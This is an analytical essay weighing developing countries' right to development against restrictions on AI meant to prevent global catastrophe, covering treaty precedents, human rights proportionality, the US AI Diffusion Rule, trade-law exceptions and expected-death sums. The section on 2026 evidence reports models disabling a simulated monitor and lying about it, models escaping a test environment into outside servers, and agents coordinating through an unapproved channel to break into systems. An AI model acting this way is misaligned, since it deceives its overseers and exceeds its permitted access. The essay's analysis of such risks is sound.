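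In a July 2025 advisory opinion on states' climate obligations, the International Court of Justice concluded that a state's status as developed or developing depends on its current circumstances and can change. It also concluded that states don't have unlimited discretion over their climate plans, and that customary law requires every state, including those outside the climate treaties, to take care to prevent significant harm to the climate. How much a state must do depends partly on its means. The opinion isn't binding, but it makes it harder for a government to argue that it may ignore a shared danger simply because it was poor in 1992, when the UN climate convention was adopted.

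The climate precedent does not carry over to AI because a single exempt laboratory might be able to cause a catastrophe. Exempting a small country from emissions limits does little harm, since emissions come from billions of sources and add up slowly.

### What made the difference

The table compares the treaties on four points that seem to explain much of their success or failure.

| Treaty | Substitute for what countries gave up | Money for poorer countries | Same end-point for all | Outside checks |
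|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nuclear (1968) | Imported fuel, which some distrust | Some, for civilian projects | No | Inspections |
| Biological weapons (1972) | Not needed | Little | Yes | None |
| Chemical weapons (1993) | Not needed | Some technical help | Yes | Inspections |
| Ozone (1987, with fund from 1990) | Yes, at modest cost | Yes, for the extra costs | Nearly | National reports and air samples |
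| Kyoto (1997) | Mostly expensive then | Some, through credits | No | National reports and expert reviews |
| Paris (2015) | Increasingly cheap | Late, and largely loans | A shared temperature goal only | National reports and expert reviews |

Substitutes probably did the most to reconcile development claims with shared dangers. The price of solar panels fell by around 90 per cent in the 2010s, and countries that had resisted limits on fossil fuels began to buy them in large quantities. Pakistan imported about 17 gigawatts of panels in 2024 because its households and factories wanted cheaper electricity, though no treaty required it to. In the 1980s, chemical companies such as DuPont also became much more willing to accept limits on CFCs once they expected to sell the replacements.

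The ozone treaty provides the best evidence that funding helps bring countries into an agreement, because the parties tried it first without a fund and then with one. India and China joined only after the fund was added. Other things, including the science, also changed in the three years between the two versions, and trade restrictions were making it more costly to stay out. But the Indian government had made money and technology its conditions for joining, so the fund was very likely decisive. It was also fairly cheap, since it covered only the difference in cost between the old equipment and the new.

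The Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty has lasted for more than fifty years with two classes of members, which suggests that it is less essential than one might expect for all members to end up with the same obligations. Still, the five recognised nuclear powers have kept their weapons despite committing in article VI to negotiate disarmament, and other governments raise this at every review conference. A temporary difference seems much easier to defend than a permanent one. Under the Montreal Protocol, developing countries were allowed to use CFCs for ten years longer than other countries and then gave them up too, but nobody knows when the nuclear powers will disarm.

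Verification matters most when one cheater can do great damage. A hidden CFC factory delays the recovery of the ozone layer a little, and scientists can detect its emissions in the air. The Soviet germ programme could have killed millions of people, and the biological weapons convention gave other countries no way to find it. Money and a fair timetable can persuade a government to join a treaty, but other countries still need a way to check that it complies.

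## When may the right be limited in law?

An export control on chips restricts countries that have not agreed to it, unlike the Montreal Protocol's limits on chemicals, which countries accept by joining. The exporting state therefore needs a legal ground other than consent. Suppose the right to development covers some building of AI, such as training a national model. The exporting state can then argue either that the right does not extend to dangerous projects, or that it does but the law permits limiting it.

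### Limits inside the right

If a dangerous project falls outside the right, nobody has to weigh it against anything. Under article 9(1) of the United Nations Declaration, each aspect of the right should be considered "in the context of the whole". A government therefore can't rely on the words "contribute to" in article 1 and ignore article 7, on disarmament. According to the preamble, peace and security are also essential elements for realising the right. On this reading, a rule that keeps the peace protects development even when it slows a particular project.

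This is a fair reading, but article 7 supports international control of weapon-like models much better than it supports one country's export list. Article 9(2), which rules out readings contrary to the UN's purposes and principles, also favours international control. Under the UN Charter, those purposes include keeping the peace through "effective collective measures", and the first principle is the sovereign equality of states. An exporter that cites article 9(2) to defend a list it wrote alone has to show that the list is consistent with both.

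The draft covenant that Akram presented would exclude some projects by definition, because under article 3(g) the right to development "cannot be realized if development is unsustainable". A laboratory that might cause a global catastrophe could hardly call its work sustainable. But it is hard to prove that an AI project is unsustainable. The 1987 report that popularized sustainable development was about environmental problems, many of which scientists could measure. No comparable measurement shows at what size a training run becomes unsustainable, and nobody has shown that a model like Apertus is.

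Article 21 of the draft covenant would help a little, because it would require states to set up ways of assessing in advance the risks of their policies and of companies' conduct. A UN Human Rights Council commentary on an earlier version gives the example of a large dam that displaces farmers, which may need a much more rigorous assessment than smaller projects. A regulator could distinguish a frontier training run from a translation model in the same way. An exporting state would also have to assess its own laws, including its chip controls.

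In resolution 80/207, the General Assembly repeated that a lack of development doesn't justify cutting back other human rights. A poor country therefore can't use poverty to justify running a laboratory without the precautions that protect people's lives. But this principle concerns what a government may do to people's rights, and it doesn't authorise a different government to withhold chips.

### Life and future generations

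An exporter can argue better from the right to life than from the bare phrase "national security". The United States has ratified the Covenant on Civil and Political Rights, which protects this right. In General Comment 36 of 2018, the committee of experts that monitors the Covenant concluded that states must protect people from reasonably foreseeable threats to life, including those from private actors. It also concluded that states must take all necessary measures to stop the spread of weapons of mass destruction and to keep them from non-state groups. If a model could guide a small group through making a pandemic virus, a state would have trouble reconciling these duties with letting the model spread.

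General Comment 36 isn't binding, however, and a general-purpose model isn't a weapon. The committee also thought that protecting life includes dealing with widespread disease, hunger and poverty. Both supporters and opponents of restrictions can therefore invoke the right to life, which also belongs to a patient in Kisumu whose cancer goes unnoticed because the clinic lacks a good diagnostic tool.

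Future generations raise a harder legal question because they don't exist yet. In *Right to development of children and future generations*, Deva (2024) acknowledges that scholars disagree about whether future generations can hold rights. Nearly all the international texts he reviews mention only their needs or interests. The exception is the Maastricht Principles of 2023, which experts wrote and no government has signed. Deva replies that having a right is different from being able to exercise it. Infants do have rights they can't exercise, but infants exist, so his reply doesn't fully answer the objection.

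Whether future people have rights matters less here than one might expect. Deva uses the word "rights" mainly to put future people on an equal footing with present people when the two conflict, and he would settle such conflicts with ordinary principles such as proportionality. He thinks decision makers should consider how foreseeable, severe, probable and irreversible a harm is. An event that killed most of humanity would be about as severe and irreversible as a harm can be, which favours restrictions on frontier AI, but people disagree widely about its probability. Deva also relies on the precautionary principle, under which a lack of full scientific certainty is no reason to postpone "cost-effective measures" against serious or irreversible damage. An exporter would still have to show that its measure is cost-effective. Slower growth today would also affect people born later in developing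 countries.

The UN human rights office has applied precaution to AI more narrowly. Its June 2026 report on the subject says states should refrain from deploying AI, or prohibit it, where they can't effectively reduce the risks, according to *United Nations High Commissioner for Human Rights*, a summary by the University of Padova Human Rights Centre. The examples are policing, border management, welfare and the armed forces. This advice concerns how governments use AI, so it gives little support to limiting the size of the models a country may train.

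### How the proportionality test works

Where the right does apply, the obvious place to look for permitted limits is article 4 of the United Nations' *International Covenant on Economic, Social and Cultural Rights* (1966). A state may limit these rights only by law, only as far as the nature of the rights allows, and "solely for the purpose of promoting the general welfare in a democratic society". The committee that monitors the Covenant explained in General Comment 25, on science, how to apply this. Its explanation amounts to a proportionality test with five steps. Take a law that lets only high-security laboratories work with live Ebola virus:

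1. **Legal basis.** A law must set the limit, so that a scientist can find out what it forbids.
2. **Aim.** The limit must serve the general welfare, and preventing an epidemic does.
3. **Suitability.** The limit must actually help. An accident in a sealed laboratory is less likely to infect people outside.
4. **Necessity.** If several measures would achieve the aim, the state must choose the least restrictive. A safety course for staff would restrict scientists less, but it wouldn't contain an accident.
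5. **Balance.** The burden must not outweigh the benefit, and the core of the right must survive. Other scientists can still study the virus's genes without handling live virus.

The state has to justify the limit, and the committee described this burden as strict when a limit affects the content of research. In an earlier comment on health, the committee said that limits should be temporary and open to review. General Comment 25 also endorses precaution, which allows a state to act before it is certain of a danger if the harm would be serious and effectively irreversible. But the committee called the principle controversial when governments apply it to research itself, and it insisted that any limit on research must still satisfy article 4.

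Article 4, the general clause, doesn't mention national security, but article 8, on trade unions, does, which suggests that the drafters left it out of article 4 deliberately. An exporter can answer that a people at war has little welfare to promote. This argument is convincing for a control that really prevents an attack, but not for everything officials describe as national security.

Article 20 of the draft covenant is stricter. It allows limits on the right to development only where they result directly from a lawful limit on another human right. According to the UN Human Rights Council commentary, the drafters considered "general welfare" and "national security" too vague. Development promotes the general welfare, so a government could have used that exception to defeat the right. In the commentary's example of a permitted limit, a state restricts people's movement to protect public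 health and hinders development as a result. Iran wanted to delete even this exception, which would have made the right absolute, while Argentina thought the clause might be too broad.

A party that wanted to restrict AI would therefore have to name the other right it was limiting. This would most likely be the right to science, whose limits are in article 4, so the same test would apply under the draft. This fits the view, which Mussi (2026) considers in *The Draft International Covenant on the Right to Development*, that the right to development may work more as a framework for interpreting other rights than as a separate entitlement.

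### Can people abroad rely on the test?

Article 4 seems to have been written for a state's treatment of its own people. It refers to rights "provided by the State" and to the welfare of a democratic society, presumably the one that makes the law. The International Court of Justice said in 2004 that the Covenant's rights are "essentially territorial", although it accepted that a state also has duties in foreign territory where it exercises jurisdiction. The United States has no such jurisdiction in Kenya and has never ratified the Covenant.

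Article 2(1) supports the opposite view, because it obliges parties to realise the rights "individually and through international assistance and co-operation" and doesn't mention territory. In 1997 the committee applied the Covenant to economic sanctions. It concluded that people don't lose their basic rights because of what their leaders have done, and that states imposing sanctions must take those rights fully into account. That reasoning would readily extend to a chip embargo that kept equipment out of hospitals.

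Courts and committees have disagreed in climate cases, which raise a similar problem. In 2021 the UN's committee on children's rights accepted that a state can owe duties to children abroad if it controls the source of the emissions that harm them. In 2024 the European Court of Human Rights refused to let six young Portuguese people sue 32 foreign states over climate change. A court that rejected the climate claim would almost certainly reject a claim over a refused chip export licence. The exporting state controls the licence as fully as any state controls its power stations, but emissions injure people directly, whereas a refused licence deprives them of something they might have bought.

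Article 10 of the draft covenant would settle much of the doubt between its parties by forbidding them to impair another state's ability to meet its obligations under the right to development. But the legal scholar Mesenbet Assefa Tadeg noted in 2025 that important parts of states' commitments in the draft remain unclear, and that academic writers have paid too little attention to its international side.

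Under current law, exporters probably have the stronger argument. The test is still useful as a standard of justification, since a government that says it is protecting humanity ought to be able to explain its controls to the people they disadvantage. But if foreigners can rely on the test, it must also take their welfare into account. Otherwise a state could justify any control that benefited its own citizens.

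### The AI Diffusion Rule, step by step

The AI Diffusion Rule, which would have given most countries a quota of American AI chips, is a good test case even though the United States withdrew it in May 2025. No court would have applied article 4 to the rule, so the question is whether the United States could have justified it to someone who did apply that article.

The Commerce Department's rule had a clear legal basis in the Export Control Reform Act of 2018. The department published the rule with its country lists and quotas, so a data-centre company in Nairobi could look up where Kenya stood. But if an official refused a licence unreasonably, the company had little recourse, because the Act exempts such decisions from the ordinary American law on challenging government agencies in court.

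The rule's aim is more doubtful. When the White House announced the rule, it warned that powerful AI could help people develop weapons of mass destruction, mount cyberattacks and carry out mass surveillance. Preventing any of these would promote the general welfare. But in the same announcement, the White House also said it was essential that "the world's AI runs on American rails", which is a commercial and strategic aim. Under the 2018 Act itself, national security requires American leadership in science and manufacturing.

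Governments often have several motives, and it would be unreasonable to reject a measure that prevents epidemics because it also helps an industry. Yet article 4 contains the word "solely". The control on model weights fits the stated dangers quite well, since it covered only closed models trained with more than 10²⁶ FLOP. The quotas fit them less well. A country that put its default quota of 50,000 chips into one data centre could have done the following in 90 days, at 30 per cent of peak speed:

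50,000 × (9.9 × 10¹⁴) × 0.3 × (7.8 × 10⁶ seconds) ≈ 1.2 × 10²⁶ FLOP

That is just above the level at which the rule treated a model's weights as sensitive. The quota was to last until 2027, by which time the leaders would have moved well beyond this scale. So it was better designed to keep countries behind the United States than to keep them below a fixed danger threshold. A defender could reply that nobody knows where that threshold is, and that the most capable models are the most worrying. That is reasonable, but it would also support limits on American developers, and the rule did not limit how much they could train at home.

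The United States could point to smuggling to show that the rule was suitable. The Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank, estimated that smugglers brought between 10,000 and several hundred thousand AI chips into China in 2024. Some of this trade went through third countries, and a quota limits how many chips anyone can divert from one of them. However, the rule did not cover models with published weights. DeepSeek, a Chinese company, released its R1 model for anyone to download a week after the White House announced the rule. Published models were then generally weaker than the best closed ones, so this omission was less serious than it looks, but it would have become more serious if they had caught up.

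The rule seems weakest on necessity. The Commerce Department could have licensed any data centre that passed security inspections, wherever it was, and the rule already did something like this for approved companies. But even the most trusted of these companies could place no more than 7 per cent of their AI computing power in any one country outside the favoured group. It is hard to see why a data centre in Nairobi that inspectors have found secure would become dangerous once its owner has more than 7 per cent of its computing power in Kenya.

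The best defence of the quotas is that inspections can fail. The Commerce Department had only about a dozen export control officers stationed abroad, and a government can seize a data centre on its territory whatever the owner promised. This justifies some caution about very large sites in unstable countries, but it doesn't explain why the same percentage applied to Switzerland. The next administration also showed that it considered a milder policy adequate when it dropped the quotas and kept the controls on China, though it may simply have worried less about the risks.

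The country groups raise the question of discrimination. ESCR-Net's *Limburg Principles on the Implementation of the International Covenant*, a guide to the Covenant that legal experts wrote in 1986, treats the ban on discrimination in article 2(2) as binding immediately and in full, unlike duties that states may fulfil gradually. The ban covers "national or social origin" and "other status". But the rule sorted destinations and company headquarters, not individuals, so a Kenyan engineer in Berlin could use as many chips as her German colleagues. In a 2021 case between Qatar and the United Arab Emirates, the International Court of Justice decided that "national origin" in the UN treaty against racial discrimination doesn't include current nationality. Treating countries differently for an objective reason is therefore probably not discrimination in itself.

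The United States said it favoured certain countries mainly because they had good safeguards against diversion and shared its security interests, but it applied these reasons unevenly. Poland and Portugal had quotas even though both belong to NATO and to the Wassenaar Arrangement on export controls, while neutral Ireland had no quota. Officials may have had confidential evidence about particular countries, but they published no score that a government could challenge and no standard that it could meet to join the top group. The sorting could therefore be called arbitrary, an objection that published criteria could have largely answered.

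Those affected had little chance to be heard. The Commerce Department invited comments from anyone, including foreigners, but only after it had issued the rule. The deadline was 15 May 2025, by which time the new administration had abandoned the rule. Two European commissioners objected publicly on the day of the White House announcement because the rule split the EU's members between groups. Officials had a reason for secrecy beforehand, since buyers stockpile chips when they expect a control, but they could have consulted governments about the criteria without revealing the date or the size of the quotas. General Comment 25 calls for participation and transparency especially when the risks of a technology are controversial, as they are here.

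The United States does best on balance. One buyer could order about 1,700 chips a year outside the quota. Running at 30 per cent of peak speed, those chips could train the small Apertus model in about two and a half weeks and the large one in about five months. A university in a middle-group country could therefore still adapt models and even train a national one, so the core of the right survived, as far as it covers building. The burden fell mainly on countries such as India and Brazil, which might have wanted far more chips, and on anyone planning beyond 2027.

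On this assessment, although the harm was modest, a quota for Kenya or Switzerland fails the test because milder measures were available and no one was required to hear the people affected. The control on the weights of the largest closed models comes much closer to passing.

### The security exception in trade law

In a real dispute, an exporting government would probably rely on trade law instead of answering these questions. The World Trade Organization's main treaty on goods (GATT) generally forbids quotas on exports as well as imports, and it forbids members from favouring some trading partners over others. The Diffusion Rule would have broken both prohibitions unless an exception applied.

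Article XXI of GATT lets a member take "any action which it considers necessary" to protect its essential security interests in certain circumstances. They include trade in nuclear materials, trade in arms and in other goods that directly or indirectly supply a military establishment, and "war or other emergency in international relations". The United States has long maintained that "it considers" lets each government alone decide whether the exception covers its actions. If so, article XXI rules out a proportionality test, because nobody else may review the government's aims or ask whether a milder measure was available.

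In a 2019 dispute between Russia and Ukraine, a WTO panel decided that it could check for itself whether an emergency existed. Beyond that, the government only had to act in good faith and show that its measure was plausibly connected to its security. Russia won on that basis. In 2022, panels rejected the American security defence of tariffs on steel and aluminium because they found no emergency of the required kind. The United States appealed, but the WTO's appeal body has had too few members to hear cases since 2019, partly because the United States blocked appointments. The 2022 rulings are therefore not binding.

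China requested formal talks at the WTO about the American chip controls in December 2022, and the United States replied that the WTO was not the right place to discuss national security. The clause on supplying a military establishment is a serious defence for restricting sales to Chinese companies with military customers. The defence is much less plausible for a quota on chip sales to Kenya, unless the United States could show that chips sold there would probably reach a foreign army.

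A defence under GATT excuses only a breach of trade law, so a state could win at the WTO and still have to justify its restriction under human rights law. An earlier draft of the covenant on the right to development, on which the UN Human Rights Council document comments, would have overridden existing treaty rights where exercising them contravened the covenant's object and purpose. The Holy See objected that this would create a hierarchy of treaties in practice. The final text, which Akram endorsed, leaves existing rights and obligations unaffected, so an exporting state that joined the covenant would keep its security exception.

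The strongest legal basis for a limit on AI would be a binding decision of the UN Security Council. GATT has a separate exception for action that members take under the UN Charter to maintain peace, and article 103 of the Charter gives Charter obligations priority over those in other treaties. In 2004 the Council used its power to bind states to require all of them to control exports that could help non-state groups obtain nuclear, chemical or biological weapons. It could do something similar for dangerous AI models, but only if neither the United States nor China vetoed the decision.

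## How does the claim weigh against the risk of global catastrophe?

International law gives Kenya few ways to challenge an exporter that refuses it AI chips, but a lawful restriction can still be wrong, and Kenyans can ask whether the risk of global catastrophe justifies what they lose. The question is hard to answer because experts disagree about the risk, economists are unsure about the loss, and philosophers disagree about how to compare the two.

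### The evidence of danger in 2026

The *International AI Safety Report 2026*, a scientific review prepared with help from more than 100 experts, says AI systems could permanently escape human control only if they had the ability to evade it, a tendency to use that ability, and enough access to do harm. It concluded in February 2026 that current systems lacked the ability. AI agents, programs that carry out long tasks on their own, still lost track of their progress and failed at longer jobs. But in some worrying laboratory tests, models told to reach a goal "at all costs" disabled a simulated monitoring system and then gave false answers about what they had done.

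The summer's events made part of that assessment look dated. In July OpenAI confirmed that two of its models had left their isolated test environment and entered the servers of Hugging Face, a platform where developers publish AI models, according to Infobae's *Stanford midió cinco años de inteligencia artificial* (2026). Nobody had told them to do this. METR, an American organisation that tests AI models, reported in August that about 1,200 agents had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files through an unapproved channel, and that about 700 of them joined the attack. Anthropic disclosed at the end of July that its models had broken into three real organisations during badly configured tests.

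These incidents are good evidence that AI agents can break into real systems, and coordinate to do it, without being told to, but weaker evidence that AI could cause a catastrophe. OpenAI was measuring how well its models could hack and had removed the usual safeguards. Infobae reports that the agents were trying to cheat in the test, while METR thought they were mainly trying to learn how the scoring worked, and neither explanation involves a plan against people.

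Developers have also found dangerous abilities in their own models. In 2025 several of them added safeguards because they couldn't rule out that a new model would help a novice make a biological weapon. In June 2026 Anthropic wrote in its system card for Mythos 5, a report on the model's tests, that without safeguards the model "can significantly uplift well-resourced threat actors". But Anthropic judged that the model fell short of its threshold for novel chemical or biological weapons. In September OpenAI said GPT-6 Astra was its first model to reach the level of cyber capability it calls "Critical".

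It is hard to know how much these findings mean. A person with good instructions still has to grow the virus, and the *International AI Safety Report* says experts can't easily tell how far these practical obstacles still hold attackers back. Companies also test their own products, and the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI, the UN's expert body, warned in July that government experts mostly see the test data developers choose to share. The panel also found no scientific guarantee that AI agents will follow instructions.

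Any estimate of the danger also goes out of date quickly. *AI #197*, a newsletter on AI by thezvi, reports that American security agencies issued a statement in December on recent advances in cryptography, and that companies including Google and Microsoft joined the government in urging a rapid move to new encryption. Thezvi expects AI to gain further abilities that nobody considered in advance.

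Experts disagree too much for any single probability to represent their views. According to the *International AI Safety Report*, some find human extinction plausible, while others believe that AI will never acquire the necessary abilities or that monitoring will catch the problem in time. Ezra Karger and colleagues measured this disagreement in a 2022 forecasting tournament, reported in *Forecasting Existential Risks* (2023). The median AI expert gave a 3 per cent chance that AI would cause human extinction by 2100. The median superforecaster, someone with a strong record of predicting world events, gave 0.38 per cent. Months of discussion hardly narrowed the gap. Both groups answered before ChatGPT came out, and nobody has a record of predicting extinctions.

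### What countries might forgo

The benefits are uncertain too. Schindler, Tiffin and colleagues (2026), in *Unlocking the Potential*, a paper for the International Monetary Fund (IMF), combined measures of how much work AI could affect in sub-Saharan Africa with scenarios of how fast it might spread. Three of them gave the main results in *Africa Can Grow Faster With AI* (IPS, 2026). At the region's current preparedness, AI would add 0.2 per cent to its economy over ten years. With better electricity, internet access and skills, it would add about 4 per cent. The region's economy is worth roughly $2 trillion, so 4 per cent is about $80 billion a year by the end of that decade, or $60 per person.

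The low figure is plausible. Goko reported for Reuters that Sub-Saharan Africa ranks last on the IMF's index of preparedness for AI. Most of the difference between the two figures depends on power lines and training, which a chip embargo doesn't directly affect.

The World Bank's *AI offers lifeline to developing economies in an era of weak growth* (2026), an August statement, was more hopeful. It said AI could let developing countries do in a decade what might otherwise take a century, if their governments quickly close the gaps in power, connectivity, skills and institutions. It estimated that AI could noticeably raise productivity in 16.2 per cent of jobs in developing economies and put 4.5 per cent at risk of automation. But the study behind the statement, the World Bank's *World Development Report 2026* (2026), says definitive evidence of faster growth or better services on a large scale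 is hard to find.

Many of the Bank's examples are modest. In the Indian state of Telangana, an AI weather forecast led some small farmers to spend up to a third more on their farms and saved others as much as $560 each. In the optimistic scenarios that the Bank published in June, the 2030s would be the best decade for global growth since the 1970s, but in the others AI would not fully reverse the current slowdown, according to Digital Watch's *World Bank says AI may reshape global growth trajectory*.

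These forecasts are mostly about using and adapting AI. The Bank doesn't consider building frontier models a realistic goal for most developing countries in the near future, and the IMF economists say African countries don't need to build them. A ban on frontier training would therefore reduce these countries' forecast gain only slightly over the next ten years, provided they could still use and adapt what others build. A ban on all building would reduce it more, but neither the IMF nor the World Bank estimates how much more, or how many lives any of these gains would save.

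### An illustrative sum

This example shows only how one might compare the two sides, and its numbers of lives and most of its probabilities are invented. Suppose other states stop a country of 100 million people from building AI, and its own models would have saved 200,000 lives over the next ten years. That estimate is generous, because about 7 million people would die in such a country over those years at a typical death rate, so the models would have to prevent nearly 3 per cent of all deaths.

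The ban might also lower the chance of a catastrophe that kills all 8.2 billion people on Earth. Expected deaths are the number of deaths multiplied by their probability, so the ban breaks even when:

reduction in risk × 8,200,000,000 = 200,000

The ban then prevents more deaths on average than it leads to if it lowers the risk by more than 200,000 ÷ 8,200,000,000, or about 1 in 41,000. If people in the country can still use foreign AI services, and these preserve nine-tenths of the benefit, the ban leads to only 20,000 deaths, and the required reduction falls to about 1 in 410,000.

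These figures seem to justify almost any ban, since even the superforecasters' 0.38 per cent is more than 150 times as large as 1 in 41,000. But that estimate covers all AI development in the world up to 2100. What matters for the sum is the risk that this one country's building adds to the risk everyone already faces:

added risk = chance that the country builds something dangerous × chance that it then causes a catastrophe × chance that nobody else would have caused one anyway

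If these chances are 1 in 1,000, 1 in 100 and 1 in 2, the added risk is 1 in 200,000, and a ban that removes it saves 41,000 lives on average. That would justify a ban that leads to 20,000 deaths, but not one that leads to 200,000. In this example, the ban is defensible only if people keep access to foreign services.

A country far below the frontier may have a close to zero chance of building something dangerous. Anyone can already download stronger models than Apertus, so a person planning an attack would gain little if another country trained a model like Apertus. A ban could increase the danger if it drove a determined government to build in secret, or if it left the country without engineers who could recognise an AI-assisted attack.

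The same calculation applies to countries at the frontier. Suppose a ban on American development led to deaths in the United States at the same rate, 2 for every 1,000 people. About 680,000 of its 340 million people would die, and the ban would break even if it lowered the probability of catastrophe by about 1 in 12,000. The superforecasters' estimate, spread evenly over the years to 2100, is about 1 in 2,000 per decade for the whole world. Even on this fairly low estimate, stopping American developers would be worthwhile if it removed a sixth of the risk. It might not remove that much if Chinese developers carried on, and the rest of the world would also lose the benefit of future American models.

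A worldwide ban would avoid the problem of rivals who carry on, but it would cause deaths everywhere. At the same rate, 16.4 million people would die, and the ban would have to lower the risk by 1 in 500 for the expected lives saved to equal the lives lost. The superforecasters' estimate of the risk is below that level, while the AI experts' estimate, about 1 in 260 per decade, is above it. So if a ban could remove all the risk, stopping AI development everywhere would save more lives than it lost on the experts' figures, but not on the superforecasters'.

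The answer also changes with the size of the disaster. If a catastrophe killed a tenth of humanity, a ban on the country of 100 million would need to lower its probability by about 1 in 4,100. The calculation includes only deaths, so it leaves out income, schooling and self-government, which a ban might also reduce, and the people who would never be born if humanity went extinct.

### Views that reject the sum

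Many philosophers object to adding up deaths in this way. Some treat rights as constraints, so that one may not kill an innocent person even to save five others. Robert Nozick defended a strict version of this view in *Anarchy, State, and Utopia* (1974), but left open whether people may break such constraints to avoid "catastrophic moral horror". Threshold deontologists, including Michael Moore, hold that people may break them once enough is at stake.

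Suppose a state may override the right to build only if doing so saves a hundred lives for every life lost. The ban on the country of 100 million then has to lower the risk of extinction by about 1 in 410. The figure of a hundred is arbitrary, and the legal scholar Larry Alexander objected in *Deontology at the Threshold* (2000) that any threshold would be. This doesn't seem to be enough reason to reject thresholds. Most people think a government may quarantine a healthy traveller to stop an epidemic but not to stop a cold, even though nobody can say exactly how bad a disease has to be to justify quarantine.

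A more serious difficulty is that there are rights on both sides. People have a right not to be exposed to a serious danger of death, so a country that built a very dangerous model would violate the rights of its own citizens and everyone else's, and the right to development doesn't permit that. But people can't object to every risk, however small, because then nobody could drive a car. If a model adds only a negligible risk, others have no complaint strong enough to override a country's freedom to build it. This view therefore protects a laboratory in Accra that trains a modest model much better than it protects a frontier developer.

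In *What We Owe to Each Other* (1998), the philosopher T. M. Scanlon rejected adding up harms across people. Under his theory, contractualism, an act is wrong if it breaks principles that nobody could reasonably reject, and each person may object only on their own behalf. On this view, no number of headaches outweighs one person's death. Johann Frick and other philosophers have applied the theory to risk by comparing how much each policy worsens an individual's prospects.

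In the example, the ban raises the average resident's chance of dying over the decade by 200,000 in 100 million, or 1 in 500. It also lowers her risk of dying in the catastrophe, so her complaint against the ban is 1 in 500 minus that reduction. A Canadian loses nothing from the ban, and her complaint against letting the country build is the risk that its building adds. The Canadian's complaint is stronger only if that risk is above 1 in 1,000. It makes no difference that billions of other people could make the same complaint.

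Contractualism suits the right to development well, because a world majority can't override a small group of patients by numbers alone. Scanlon also gives some extra weight to the complaints of people who are already badly off. But the results are hard to accept when the whole world is at risk. If a country added a 1 in 2,000 chance of extinction by building AI capacity, the expected toll would be 4.1 million lives, and the resident's complaint would still prevail over everyone else's. Contractualists also have trouble explaining what would be bad about extinction apart from the deaths of people now alive. Elizabeth Finneron-Burns accepted this in *What's Wrong with Human Extinction?* (2017), because people who never exist have no complaint.

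Counting future generations creates the opposite problem. If there might be 10¹⁶ future people, lowering the risk of extinction by only 1 in 50 billion is enough to offset the ban's harm. A state could then justify almost any deprivation by claiming that it might slightly reduce the risk. Philosophers call this kind of reasoning fanaticism. The same reasoning can also support lifting the ban, because perhaps a student in Nairobi would discover how to prevent the catastrophe if her university could buy chips.

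Georges-Louis Leclerc de Buffon, an eighteenth-century French naturalist, suggested treating any probability below 1 in 10,000 as zero. That was roughly the chance that a man of 56 would die within the next day, which men of that age don't usually worry about. By this rule, an added risk of 1 in 200,000 is no reason to restrict the country. But if a hundred countries each added a risk of 1 in 50,000, each could ignore its own contribution even though together they added about 1 in 500.

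There may be no fully satisfying rule. In *A Paradox for Tiny Probabilities and Enormous Values* (2024), Nick Beckstead and Teruji Thomas showed that every theory has at least one unwelcome result: it lets a tiny chance of an enormous gain outweigh any certain good, permits people to give up enormous gains to avoid a tiny increase in risk, or ranks options inconsistently.

However, 1 in 41,000 isn't tiny by the standards of safety engineering. American nuclear regulators aim to keep the chance of severe damage to a reactor's core below about 1 in 10,000 a year, and the chance of a large early release of radioactivity below 1 in 100,000. Their engineers can base such estimates on records of failed pumps and valves, but nobody can tell whether a country's AI programme adds a risk of 1 in 20,000 or 1 in 80,000. The sum would support a ban only at the higher risk. This uncertainty is a better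 reason to distrust the sum than the smallness of the numbers.

The table gives the reduction in risk at which the ban on the country of 100 million breaks even under each method.

| Method | All benefits of building lost | Nine-tenths preserved |
|---|---|---|
| Expected deaths, if everyone would die | 1 in 41,000 | 1 in 410,000 |
| Expected deaths, if a tenth of humanity would die | 1 in 4,100 | 1 in 41,000 |
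| Rights that give way at 100 lives to 1 | 1 in 410 | 1 in 4,100 |
| Strongest individual complaint | 1 in 1,000 | 1 in 10,000 |

At an added risk of 1 in 200,000, only someone who adds up deaths and expects the catastrophe to kill everyone could support the ban, and only if foreign services stayed available. At 1 in 100, every method in the table would support it.

### The poor would die too

The best argument for restriction is that a catastrophe would also harm the people who claim the right. An engineered pandemic would hurt Bangladesh even if Bangladesh had no part in causing it. Poor countries might well suffer most, since they have fewer hospital beds and less money for emergencies. The UN panel similarly thinks the global South is more exposed to the misuse of AI because it has less capacity to limit the damage.

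A government that cared only about its own citizens would therefore still have a reason to accept limits. For the country of 100 million, a ban that leads to 200,000 deaths is justified on those grounds alone if it lowers the risk of catastrophe by more than 1 in 500. If foreign services preserve nine-tenths of the benefit, the threshold falls to 1 in 5,000. Both thresholds are much higher than 1 in 41,000, but a ban on a frontier project with poor safeguards could meet them.

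A single failure of governance might also be enough to cause a global catastrophe. Abungu, Malonza and Adan (2023), in *Can Apparent Bystanders Distinctively Shape an Outcome?*, quote a warning that governance of AI is "only as good as the worst governed country, company, or technology". They argue that countries such as India, Singapore and Brazil could matter a great deal for catastrophic risk, even though most research concentrates on the United States, China and Europe. Some of these countries may host the computers that train dangerous models. India had already deployed 18 machines under its national supercomputing programme when they wrote. Engineers in these countries could also adapt an open model in a dangerous way.

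A reckless company could move to a country exempt from the restrictions. This is a strong argument against permanently exempting countries because they are poor, as negotiators did at Kyoto. But it applies only to countries where someone could realistically build or adapt a dangerous system. That includes India, which has the engineers and the computers, but probably not Chad in the next ten years.

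The concern about safety also applies to the leaders in AI. The agents that broke into real organisations in 2026 came from two of the best-funded laboratories in the United States, so wealth and expertise don't guarantee safety. One can reply that the public knows about these cases partly because the companies disclosed them, and that a secretive laboratory elsewhere might have hidden the same accident. That possibility is a reason to inspect laboratories everywhere, including the American ones.

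Supporters of restriction can add that a country can recover from delay but not from extinction. If the danger turns out to be imaginary, Ghana can train its models ten years later, though some of its engineers will have moved abroad by then. But a patient who dies in the meantime can't benefit from those models. Restriction is easier to defend if patients can still get treatment during the delay, which again depends on access to models that others build.

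Abungu and colleagues also consider what would happen if developing countries came to believe that they need highly capable AI to develop. They note that the claim that cutting carbon would hinder growth influenced climate negotiations. If the belief about AI is false, it could do real harm, because developing countries have often shaped international rules. The World Bank and the IMF conclude that poor countries can gain a great deal without frontier models, which should make the belief less tempting. But that conclusion will persuade few governments if they expect the owners of those models to deny them access.

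### A certain loss for a disputed danger

A Ugandan health minister could answer that her patients are dying now of diseases that doctors know how to treat, while experts disagree about whether the catastrophe is possible. The people who consider AI too dangerous for Uganda to build mostly live in countries that already have it. According to figures the UN panel cites, 118 countries, most of them in the global South, take no part in the major discussions on governing AI. A Stanford panel found in November that billions of people already feel the effects of AI but have had almost no say in how companies develop it, Infobae reported.

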